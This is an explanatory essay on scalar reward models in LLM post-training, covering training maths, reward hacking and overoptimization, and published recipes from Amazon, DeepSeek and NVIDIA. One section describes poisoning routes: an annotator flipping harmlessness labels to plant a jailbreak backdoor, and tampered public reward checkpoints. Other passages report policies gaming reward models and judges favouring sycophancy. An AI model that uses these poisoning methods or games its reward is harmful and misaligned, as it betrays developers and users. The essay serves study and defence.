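# Scalar reward models in chat, safety and writing: why they persist and whether they concentrate poisoning risk

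## What a scalar reward model is and where it sits in post-training

A scalar reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Developers train it on preference data, which consists of prompts with two or more responses each and a record of which response a person or another model preferred. The number estimates how well the response would do in such a comparison. Developers then use the reward model to train chat assistants on tasks that no program can grade, such as giving advice, declining a dangerous request or writing a story. In mathematics and coding, a program can often grade the response instead, by comparing the answer with a known solution or running the code against tests.

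### From text predictor to assistant

Pretraining produces a model that continues text, which is different from answering a question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then went on to mention Jeb Bush, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, gave the name and the dates of both terms and stopped.

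That further training is called post-training, and it usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers show the model requests paired with good answers and train it to reproduce the answers token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Preference training comes next and teaches the model which of two whole responses is better. The model therefore also learns what to avoid, which good examples alone cannot teach directly. Many developers then add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

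Reinforcement learning is also the classic method for the preference stage. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) grew out of experiments on Atari games in 2017 and became widely known with ChatGPT. The model in training, known as the policy, receives a prompt and writes one or more responses, called rollouts. Each response gets a score, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty from the score for drifting too far from a frozen copy of the starting model. Without this penalty, a policy tends, with enough optimisation, to produce responses that score well but read badly, a failure known as reward hacking.

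*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) compares the objective for RLHF with the one for checkable problems. Both maximise the expected reward of the policy's own responses. For checkable problems, the reward is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise, and the policy usually generates reasoning before it answers. A developer can therefore change the source of the reward without changing the algorithm.

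### Four ways to score a condolence letter

Suppose a user writes, "My colleague Maria's father died last week. Write her a short letter from our team, under 150 words." The policy produces two letters. Letter A acknowledges the death plainly and offers to take over Maria's Thursday meetings. Letter B is fluent and tells her that her father is in a better place and that time heals.

A verifiable reward comes from checks a program can run, such as counting the words and confirming that Maria's name appears. Both letters earn the full reward, so the policy learns nothing about which one to send. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) says rule-based rewards have done little for preference learning in general because simple rules often miss what people care about.

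A scalar reward model might return 2.0 for letter A and 0.5 for letter B, with no explanation for the difference. To find out whether letter A scored higher because it mentions the Thursday meetings, someone has to delete the mention and score the letter again.

An LLM judge is a general language model instructed to grade or compare answers. Lambert reprints a well-known judging prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. Under this prompt, the judge must weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, ignore the length and order of the answers, and give a brief explanation before naming a winner or a tie. For the two letters, the judge might explain that "a better place" assumes a faith Maria may not share.

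A generative reward model produces the same kind of output but is trained specifically to judge. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way in *Generative Reward Models*, and one of their examples shows what the training can change. A user asks for two animals that live in the ocean, and one answer names two while the other names three. The trained judge chose the answer with two because the user had asked for two, while the untrained judge credited the longer list with being more comprehensive.

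Another method is a rubric, a list of written criteria that a judge marks as met or unmet. A rubric for Maria's letter might require that it mention her father's death directly, stay under 150 words, offer some specific help and assume nothing about her religion. If the criteria carry equal weight and letter B meets two of the four, its reward is 0.5. Lambert's example, for a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition, has ten criteria. Some are close to what a program could check (exactly five artifacts), while others need nearly as much judgement as the original question (language that stimulates curiosity). The drawback, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), is that the method depends strongly on the quality of the model that does the marking.

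All of these methods produce a number, because the optimiser needs one, but a scalar reward model returns only that number. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) makes the same distinction, contrasting scalar models with generative ones, which add a written critique.

### Turning choices into scores

Preference data contain choices, and the reward model has to produce scores. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. It gives every item a hidden positive strength and sets the chance that A beats B to A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If each strength is written as e raised to a score r, the formula becomes

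P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the choice the annotator actually made:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If letter A scores 2.0 and letter B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the predicted probability that the annotator prefers A is 0.82. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20. If the annotator chose B, the loss is about 1.70, and training corrects the difference between the scores about 4.5 times as strongly.

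Adding 10 to both scores makes them 12.0 and 10.5, but the difference is still 1.5, so the probability and the loss don't change. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and you can't tell from a reward of 2.0 alone whether a letter is good. The data also don't determine how a letter's score relates to a recipe's, since annotators compare responses to the same prompt. This doesn't affect the optimal policy. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) notes that two reward functions lead to the same optimal policy if they differ only by a term that depends only on the prompt.

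The formula assumes that preferences follow a consistent ranking, because it gives each response one score. If A probably beats B and B probably beats C, then A must probably beat C. When annotators disagree about religious comfort in a condolence letter, their judgments are combined into a single score. Mahan and colleagues give this assumption as a reason for their own design, which models the choice between two responses directly without assuming a separate score for each.

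Turning a language model into such a scorer requires only a small change to its architecture. A language model's last layer converts its internal representation of the text so far into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores determine the next token. Developers usually start from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning and replace that layer with a scalar head, a small linear layer with a single output. The network processes the prompt and response together. The head then takes the representation at the last token, which is a long list of numbers, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. This sum is the reward. Computing it takes one pass through the text, while a judge that explains its scores must also generate an explanation for every rollout.

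Most of the work in building a reward model goes into the data. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model of 2022, annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Those pairs overlap heavily, and scattering them across training batches made the reward model overfit, so the developers kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch. Lambert describes a single pass through the data as common practice, also to avoid overfitting.

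### From scores to a changed policy

Because the reward model's scores have no meaningful zero, a score of 2.0 alone doesn't determine whether reinforcement learning should make the policy write more letters like that one or fewer. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, therefore has the policy write several letters for the same prompt and compares their scores. It subtracts the group's mean score from each letter's score and divides by the group's standard deviation to get that letter's advantage. Training then makes a letter's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

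If four letters score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.90, so the advantages are roughly 1.39, 0.28, −0.28 and −1.39. Training makes the wording of the third letter less likely, even though its score is positive, because its advantage is negative. Adding 10 to all four scores would not change the advantages.

Dividing by the standard deviation means that four letters whose scores differ only in the second decimal place can get advantages as large as these. When all the rollouts are about equally good, the policy may therefore be training on noise in the reward model. Lambert describes a variant that omits the division.

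GRPO drops the value model, an extra network that PPO, the older algorithm behind most early RLHF, trains to predict how much reward to expect. It can do without a learned reward model only where a program supplies the rewards, although it has a reputation for never needing one and *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes it that way. Bhaskar and colleagues, for example, ran GRPO on about 7,500 prompts from real conversations and used a downloadable scalar reward model to score the responses.

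Direct preference optimization (DPO) really does remove the separate reward model, and in its standard form the rollouts go too. Its derivation starts from the RLHF objective, reward minus a penalty for drift, whose best possible policy has a known formula. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(response) = β ln(π(response) / π_ref(response)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Here π is the probability that the policy gives the response, π_ref is the probability under the frozen starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The last term is impractical to compute because it sums over every possible response. But Bradley-Terry uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, so the term cancels, as the added 10 did. This leaves the reward model's loss with the policy's probabilities in place of the scores.

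If β = 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of letter A by 5 and lowered that of letter B by 10, the gap is 0.1 × 15 = 1.5, which gives the same preference probability (0.82) and loss (0.20) as before. The loss would also be the same if A's log-probability fell by 5 and B's by 20, and according to Lambert, both probabilities often fall in practice. He considers DPO slightly worse than reinforcement learning in quality but much more convenient.

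DPO skips the reward model, but it still depends on preference data in which a person or model has chosen between responses. Lambert reports that in most of the popular datasets for such methods, a strong language model now makes those choices by rating other models' outputs.

### Where poisoning could enter

Poisoning is deliberate tampering with training data or a training signal to change how the resulting model behaves. One form is the backdoor. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) defines a backdoored model as one that behaves normally on clean inputs but behaves as the attacker chose when a trigger appears. An attacker has three possible targets in the pipeline described above, which are the preference data, the published weights of a reward model, and the prompts for reinforcement learning.

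Preference data are the obvious target for poisoning because they come from many people and are hard to check. The attacker in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) is an ordinary annotator who submits harmful prompts and chooses which of two answers to label as more harmless. Earlier attacks reviewed in *GREAT* (2025) needed to corrupt as little as 1–5% of the data. DPO is vulnerable too. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) analyses an attacker who can only flip labels in a fixed dataset, and develops the theory for DPO itself. A reward computed by a program removes this route of attack, since there are no preference labels to corrupt. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* makes that point for training under one trusted operator, and sets aside decentralised training, where untrusted machines can submit poisoned rollouts.

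A public reward checkpoint is a reward model that others can download and use without retraining. Publishing one makes its weights a target, and anyone who uses it inherits any tampering with its training data or file. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* points out that, for downloadable models in general, safer file formats stop a model file from running hostile code when opened but do nothing about malicious behaviour in the weights. It adds that there is no standard way to verify a model's integrity across hosting platforms. A scalar reward model is also hard to inspect because it produces no written reasoning.

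The prompts matter because a backdoor in a reward model affects the policy only once the trigger appears in something the reward model scores. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* assumes that the developers will reuse the annotator's prompts in the reinforcement learning stage, where the corrupted reward model does the labelling instead of the attacker. That assumption fails if the developers draw fresh prompts from elsewhere.

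### Two open questions

Scalar reward models are still used despite familiar complaints. *C2* (2026) notes that they respond to superficial features and generalise poorly beyond their training data, and the alternatives at least produce reasons or criteria that a person can read. However, Lambert reports that generative reward models tend to trail existing reward models on reward-model benchmarks, and in 2025 Liu and colleagues reported leading results on seven such benchmarks with eight models trained on the Bradley-Terry loss alone. These benchmarks measure how well a reward model picks the better response, but they don't measure how good a policy becomes after training on its scores, which is what a developer choosing a reward needs to know.

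The other question is whether poisoning risk is now concentrated in a few public checkpoints. It might be, because Liu and colleagues used 26 million curated preference pairs, which few teams could assemble, and anyone can download the resulting models. They also found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. But a high rank doesn't show that developers use a model in training, and a flaw in one model may not appear in related ones. The risk would be concentrated only if many developers trained with the same few checkpoints and tampering with a reward model carried through to the policies that learn from its scores.

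## Why these tasks have no automatic check: the argument from the tasks themselves

The standard explanation for why scalar reward models persist starts from the tasks, which have no automatic check. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists learned preference models, human feedback and annotations by a language model as the possible sources of reward when the criteria are subjective, as with aesthetics or creativity. But only one of these is a scalar reward model. Showing that a condolence letter should be graded with a single learned number is much harder than showing that a program can't grade it.

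### What a program needs

A program can grade a response if someone set the criterion before the response was written, if people agree that meeting the criterion makes the response good, and if it is practical to run the check thousands of times. A competition mathematics problem with an answer key easily meets all three conditions. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives a more detailed list of what makes a task easy to train on: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result correlates closely with quality, and solutions are easy to rank.

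He also points out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing for it. Reading someone else's code for mistakes is tedious, but good test cases make the check quick. So the lack of a checker for chat today matters less than whether any amount of preparation could produce one.

### Chat

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied why annotators disagree in two datasets of human comparisons, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. One prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One response introduced itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other printed a database prompt and asked "Now what?" The user could have wanted either, and the request doesn't specify which. A developer could write a rule for this prompt, but it wouldn't help with the next one.

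People disagree over even simpler questions. Annotators split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to the question of whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift. Annotators took opposing sides on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving out pairs where every preference was slight or a tie. Chance-corrected agreement, which is 0 for random choices and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements that the researchers examined and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones. A developer could set a rule on length and have a program enforce it perfectly, but many users would get answers of a length they didn't want.

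The obstacle to checking factual claims is the time it takes. Wei notes that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and that it would take years to find out whether a diet of only bison and broccoli is good for people.

Some parts of a chat response can still be checked. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model on instructions that a program can verify, such as keeping a response under 200 words. This training can make people like a model's responses less, so they put it first, where a later stage of preference training could repair the damage. *QUEST* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, lets fact-checking supply at most a quarter of the reward for open-ended tasks, and an LLM judge supplies the rest. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found in controlled runs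 that policies trained only against a verifier stayed well behind on open-ended chat, regardless of where the prompts came from.

### Harmlessness

Harmlessness is also hard to check automatically, although it looks more promising because the developer can set the criterion. A company can decide that its assistant will never explain how to make a nerve agent, whether or not annotators agree, but it still has to recognise the cases where the rule applies. Another prompt from Zhang and colleagues is a request for concepts to include in a video game whose objective is to overthrow the US government. One response was a refusal, and the other took up the idea enthusiastically. A program that searches for phrases about overthrowing governments would flag the game and miss a real plot described in politer words.

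Annotators also disagree about safety where the developer hasn't set a rule. When a question asked about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, they split between a response that said there were none and one that listed some. Safety played a part in 16% of the MultiPref disagreements, and 20% involved a choice between two refusals. Neither kind appeared in the HelpSteer2 sample, so the rate depends heavily on the prompts. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) argues that such disagreement is often more than noise, because people can weigh safety against helpfulness differently and each be consistent.

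A program can easily detect a leaked card number, a blocked web address or a banned string, and it can usually detect whether a response opens with a refusal. But it can't determine whether the refusal was justified, or whether a response with no banned words would help someone do harm. The harm depends on what a reader does later, which nobody can compute during training.

### Writing

In writing, even the criterion for a good response can change with what else has been written. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) had 25 language models each write 50 responses to "Write a metaphor about time". The 1,250 answers fell into two visible clusters, a large one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. A reader who sees one river metaphor may well like it, but its originality depends on the other 1,249 answers. A program can measure how similar the responses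 are, which is how the researchers found the clusters, but rewarding difference would also reward gibberish.

Much of the rest is a matter of taste. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators preferred different poems when judging responses to a request for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky". Aesthetic taste played a part in 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 22% of those in HelpSteer2. Counting lines or searching for a forbidden word takes almost no effort, but judging a story requires reading it. In a fairly small experiment in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), the policy wrote 512 stories per step for 200 steps, or 102,400 stories in total, which is too many for a panel of readers to judge.

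Requests like these are common. Jiang and colleagues sorted short English queries that people had sent to GPT-4 and counted 26,070 open-ended ones and 8,817 closed ones.

A developer can still split a task and have a program grade the parts it can check. *Reward Engine* (2026) does this for office work such as reconciling spreadsheets. It turns hard requirements into test cases that report what was expected and what was found ("expected 78%, observed 92%: fail"), and uses rubrics to grade quality beyond those requirements. Separate grades are useful because, as *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) points out, an open-ended response can satisfy some aspects of a request and fail others, and a single pass-or-fail result would treat all those failures alike.

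### What a learned number offers

When a program can't grade a response, a scalar reward model has the advantage that it can learn preferences nobody has written down. Baldo and colleagues make this case against rubrics, which reward only what their writers thought to include. Their reward model for counselling learned from the judgments of clinical psychologists, who may recognise a good reply to a patient without being able to list what makes it good. Rubrics are also hard to write, even for experts. The team cites work by Jafari Meimandi and colleagues in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when they rated model responses with a shared, calibrated rubric. But psychiatrists who disagree when using a rubric may also disagree without one, and a reward model would learn from those judgments.

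A scalar reward model can also score responses to any prompt. A verifier needs a reference answer for each question, but a reward model needs none, as Yin and colleagues point out. Its scores aren't necessarily good, though. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, explain the difficulty by counting possible texts. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 responses of just ten tokens, and the preference data cover almost none of them. Training moves the policy's responses further from those data, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Even a small rewording produces a text that is probably not in the preference data, which may be why minor changes of phrasing can shift scores so much.

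### The cost of one training step

The remaining advantage of a scalar reward model is that it needs less compute. In a training step with 256 prompts and 16 responses to each, it scores 256 × 16 = 4,096 responses, with one pass per response.

Suppose the developer instead has a judge compare every pair of responses to the same prompt. Sixteen responses make 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs, so a step with 256 prompts needs 120 × 256 = 30,720 judgments, each with written reasoning. At 300 tokens per judgment, that is about 9.2 million tokens per policy update.

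Some developers accept this kind of computing load. Yang and colleagues used a generative reward model with 235 billion parameters to compare all pairs among 16 responses for each of 128 prompts, which makes 15,360 comparisons per step. The stage lasted about 30 steps, for a total of about 460,000 comparisons. Program checks take compute too. In the same project's coding stage, 2,048 program runs per step took 427 seconds on 384 processor cores, which is up to 80 core-seconds per run.

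However, comparing every pair is unnecessary. A judge that grades responses one at a time makes 4,096 judgments, as many as the scalar model. If each response is compared with four others, there are 32 pairs per prompt and 8,192 judgments in total. Baldo and colleagues checked each response for a list of faults in a single judge pass, using a model small enough to keep judging fast.

Scoring responses individually takes fewer judgments than comparing them in pairs, but it can be less precise. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a judge can more easily pick the better of two responses than give either an absolute score. *QUEST* reports a related problem: without a reference report to anchor the scale, about half of the responses scored close to 1. In GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a group of responses with identical scores. A scalar reward model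 saves compute by not generating written reasoning, but the 7.5-fold gap in the number of judgments comes from the choice between individual scoring and pairwise comparison.

### How optimisation wears out a score

The case against a learned score begins with reward hacking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of it. Human labels were too expensive, so the paper used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and called its score the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which were then used to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Under optimisation against a proxy, the gold reward rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy's score kept climbing.

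To track how far the policy had moved from its starting point, they used KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and took its square root as the distance d. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks one. The gold reward then followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and under reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly it wears off. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, so going twice the best distance loses the entire gain, whatever the constants. With reinforcement learning, the gain is lost at e (about 2.7) times the best distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using runs with n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully at 60,000.

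Ordinary noise doesn't explain the fall in gold reward. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, each extra point of proxy score would bring half a point of gold reward on average. Gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would never fall. A decline requires either a different kind of noise or errors that appear as optimisation moves away from familiar responses. Larger proxies and more data helped, while the penalty for drift only had the same effect as stopping early.

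Later work shows that overoptimization isn't limited to scalar reward models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in DPO and similar methods. Win rates followed the same formula as in reinforcement learning, and correcting for response length didn't prevent their decline.

More preference data buys less protection than one might hope. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

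√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. It works like choosing the best of many random draws, where each further draw is less likely to beat the best so far. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the range they tested, the data grow 500-fold but √log M grows by only about 40%. The formula fitted closely, although the labels came from a 70-billion-parameter reward model and the experiments reweighted or selected responses from a fixed model without training a policy. In their mathematical model, the limit applies to any method that learns only from the comparisons. A judge could beat it only by bringing in knowledge from elsewhere.

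In a recent example, Baldo and colleagues trained a counselling policy on a reward model alone. The policy's score on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations, rose to 3.69 and then fell to 3.37 by step 200, while the reward model's score kept rising. MindEval relies on an LLM judge, but the decline also appeared with two other judges. By the end, about 60% of replies opened with "Okay", up from almost none. In a separate run on creative writing, nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A model that scores responses one at a time can easily miss these habits, because neither is a fault in a single response.

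The reward model gave scores without reasons, so the team needed another language model to work out what it was rewarding. Every five training steps, this second model read 32 responses and looked for bad habits that training was reinforcing. The team then added about 15,000 pairs aimed at those habits to the original 30,000 or so and retrained the reward model. Quality declined again, and the new habits were mostly different. Both reward models picked the preferred response in about 78.5% of held-out pairs, so the usual accuracy test didn't show that a policy could exploit them in different ways.

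Reward models also handle disagreement among annotators poorly. Zhang and colleagues found that they separate the two responses in a contested pair about as sharply as in an agreed one. Even where most annotators had called a tie, a leading Bradley-Terry model gave the response it scored higher a 0.76 chance of winning on average, against 0.84 where annotators agreed. Training therefore pushes a policy almost as hard on a matter of taste as on a consensus. This is partly because the reward is a single number. When the researchers trained reward models to predict a distribution of rewards instead, the models were better at telling contested pairs from agreed ones.

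### Where a judge's preferences come from

One objection to replacing the scalar reward model with a judge is that the judge's preferences also came from training. A general language model has usually had preference training of its own, which affects how it interprets any vague criterion. On this view, developers who switch still rely on learned preferences, which are now harder to see.

Good evidence supports this. The generative reward model that Yang and colleagues used was itself trained with HelpSteer3, a human preference dataset. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that LLM evaluators favoured sycophantic responses about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Jiang and colleagues found that both reward models and LLM judges were less well calibrated to human ratings where annotators' tastes differed.

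Written criteria don't remove the judge's influence either, because the outcome can still depend on which model applies them. *QUEST* swapped the judge for a different model on 45 open-ended tasks with three candidate responses each. The ranking stayed the same in 28 tasks and changed in 17. Two unrelated rankings of three items would match only one time in six, so the judges agreed far more often than chance, but the choice of judge still mattered in close cases.

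Fixed rubrics can also stop being a useful training signal. Motwani and colleagues found that under a fixed rubric, the training reward rose almost to its maximum while the policy's win rate against its starting model did not consistently improve. They therefore introduced new criteria during training and rewarded each response by the share of rival responses it beat.

So the objection holds against the claim that a judge makes the reward objective, and a developer who worries about tampered preference data has to ask how the judge was trained. But the methods still differ. A rubric that caps Maria's letter at 150 words and rules out religious assumptions leaves less room for the judge's taste than asking only which letter is better. A developer can also read a criterion and quickly rewrite it without collecting new comparisons.

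The objection also weakens the case for scalar reward models, because if a general language model already contains usable preferences, there may be no need to train a separate model for them. Motwani and colleagues used a frozen copy of the policy's starting model as the judge, with no new human labels, and human readers preferred the trained policy's stories to the original model's. This can work because recognising the better of two stories is easier than writing it. A scalar reward model may still hold preferences that a general model lacks, such as those of a particular group of psychologists, or supply similar preferences with fewer resources, but the tasks themselves don't guarantee either advantage.

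## What published training recipes use for open-ended tasks

Developers can use either a scalar reward model or a judge for open-ended tasks, and their published recipes differ on which. In 2026, Amazon used a downloadable scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters to improve the chat behaviour of a model 13 times its size. DeepSeek stopped using scalar reward models. NVIDIA, which had released several scalar reward models, moved to generative ones.

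### Amazon's Rufus-Air

In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe their whole training process in unusual detail. They started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a pretrained 106-billion-parameter model with public weights, and trained it in eight stages. Supervised fine-tuning came first, then reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction following, general tool use, software engineering and web search. The last stage, which they call RLHF, was reinforcement learning against a learned reward model and used no new human labels.

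The order depends mainly on how easily the policy could game each reward. Reasoning and coding come early because programs can check the results. Instruction following uses an LLM judge with a rubric, yet it runs before two stages that use rule-based checks and execution tests. Chang and colleagues explain that the policy was already close to following instructions well, which left it little room to exploit the judge. They saw no serious reward hacking in that stage. They put RLHF last because they considered its reward the easiest to exploit and wanted to train the policy on it as briefly as possible. This order doesn't protect what the policy learned earlier, since every stage updates the same weights. Chang and colleagues don't claim that this is the best order.

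By the last stage, responses had grown longer without becoming correspondingly more useful, and no earlier stage had explicitly checked final responses for harmful or incoherent content. The last stage, RLHF, was meant to fix both problems with a single score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, one of the models that Liu and colleagues trained on 26 million preference pairs. Chang and colleagues describe no changes to this reward model. They chose a public model over an in-house one so that other teams could reproduce the stage, and reinforcement learning over DPO so that the reward would apply to the policy's own responses.

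Finding suitable prompts was harder. The team scored the responses in three public preference datasets with the Skywork model. On average, the chosen response beat the rejected one by 6.65 points in HelpSteer3, 4.98 in Arena Human Preference and 4.18 in HH-RLHF, a 2022 dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. When the team trained on HelpSteer3's prompts, however, the reward rose slowly, and scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The Skywork model separated HelpSteer3's existing responses well but couldn't reliably score the new ones the policy generated.

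The first attempt to train on HH-RLHF also failed, because using all of its prompts noticeably damaged other abilities, especially coding and instruction following. The team then removed examples with missing, empty or otherwise degenerate responses and used the prompts from the remaining 75,815 of 112,052 examples for the final run. They also excluded instruction-following and tool-use prompts, because the reward model couldn't reliably detect whether a response met complicated constraints. They report no training result for the Arena prompts.

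The final run used only the prompts from HH-RLHF and ignored its preference labels, so every preference that affected the policy in this stage came through the Skywork model, apart from a length penalty. The penalty lowers an overlong response's score only if that score is positive. This is a little odd, because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. An overlong response that scores −3 is not penalized, but adding 10 to every score would raise it to 7 and trigger the penalty.

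The results come from Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult open-ended prompts. An LLM judge, here Claude Sonnet 4, compares a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. RLHF raised the win rate from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. GLM-4.5-Air, the developer's own post-trained version of the same base model, scored 55.0% on hard prompts and 60.3% on creative writing. Amazon's recipe was far ahead on hard prompts before RLHF, and RLHF closed only part of the gap in creative writing. Chang and colleagues say they have not tried a reward model tuned for style.

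During training, they also tracked reward on Arena-Hard prompts that the policy wasn't trained on, but the scores came from the same Skywork model. Such a curve can show that the policy's gains carry over to new prompts, but not whether the policy is exploiting the reward model's mistakes, which would also raise the curve. The win rates are better evidence because a different model did the judging, but they cover only the start and end of the stage, so quality could have peaked earlier, as it did in the counselling experiment by Baldo and colleagues.

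The stage had small side effects on the abilities they monitored. Scores rose from 80.0 to 80.7 on IFBench, an instruction-following test, fell by 1.25 points on one set of competition mathematics problems, and stayed the same on another. But none of the benchmarks they compared measures harmlessness, which was one of the reasons for the stage.

### Policies that grade themselves

DeepSeek made the opposite choice for its two V4 models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company still uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it replaced the scalar reward model, which needs extensive human annotation, with rubric-guided training data and a generative reward model that evaluates the policy's responses.

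The policy also serves as the generative reward model, so the same network writes and assesses responses, and reinforcement learning improves both abilities together. DeepSeek reasons that a model that gets better at thinking through problems should also get better at judging answers. *DeepSeek-V4* calls the resulting scores highly robust and says that a small but diverse set of human annotations was enough, but it gives no measurements to support either claim.

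Having the policy grade itself could make some errors harder to notice. A separate reward model normally stays fixed during training, so its scoring doesn't change as the policy does. If a self-grading policy starts opening most of its replies with "Okay", its grading may shift to favour that habit too. The rubrics and human annotations should limit this drift, but DeepSeek hasn't given enough detail to tell how well.

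Moonshot AI described a similar method for Kimi K2 in July 2025. The model writes several responses to an open-ended prompt, then acts as a critic and compares them in pairs using written criteria. Some criteria describe the assistant's general values, and others target known forms of reward hacking. Moonshot also kept training the critic on tasks with checkable answers, hoping that better judgment there would carry over to helpfulness, creativity and safety. This training ties the critic's judgment partly to an outside standard, but learning to spot a wrong calculation may not help it much in judging a condolence letter.

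At DeepSeek, these rewards reach the finished model only indirectly. The company first trains more than ten specialists in different areas, then trains a single student to imitate them. The student writes responses, and training brings its token probabilities closer to those of its teachers by minimising

loss = Σ wᵢ · KL(π_student ‖ π_teacher i),

where wᵢ is the weight given to teacher i and KL is the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities. No reward model scores anything in this stage. The student can still pick up preferences that a teacher learned from a reward model, including any harmful ones. Anyone tracing the influence of a reward model therefore has to look at how a developer trained the teachers as well as at the final stage.

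### NVIDIA's change of method

NVIDIA's earlier recipes relied on scalar reward models. NVIDIA trained Llama 3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward entirely on the human preference dataset HelpSteer2 and used it to train a chat assistant. The reward model ranked first on RewardBench with 94.1%. *Nemotron-Cascade* (December 2025) still used a scalar reward model, built by adding a linear layer to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and training with the Bradley-Terry loss.

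The training data contained 82,000 pairs, of which about 46,000 came from HelpSteer2 and its successor. NVIDIA generated others by pairing a good answer from a weaker model with a bad answer from a stronger one. So that the bad answers weren't too easy to spot, the team gave the stronger model a slightly off-topic version of the prompt. Asking it directly for subtle errors hadn't worked.

The team also tested different base models for the reward model. RewardBench accuracy rose from 92.0% with 7 billion parameters to 95.2% with 72 billion, and the smaller reward models' scores depended more on style than on overall quality. Newer base models didn't always help. With 14 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 reached 93.2%, while Qwen3 reached 91.7% with its reasoning mode off and only 46.4% with it on. The team suspects that Qwen3's training focused on mathematics and code at the expense of human preferences.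 They also found that reward models with low RewardBench scores usually trained poor policies, but the one with the highest score didn't necessarily train the best policy.

NVIDIA ran RLHF as the first stage of reinforcement learning for Nemotron-Cascade, while Amazon ran it last. NVIDIA found that RLHF made responses less wordy and repetitive, which left more room for reasoning in the later mathematics and coding stages. It trained for about 800 steps, with 128 prompts per step and 8 responses to each, so the reward model scored roughly 820,000 responses. If a response to an English prompt mixed in other languages, NVIDIA replaced its score with the lowest score in the batch minus 10. A fixed penalty would have been unreliable because the scores have no fixed range.

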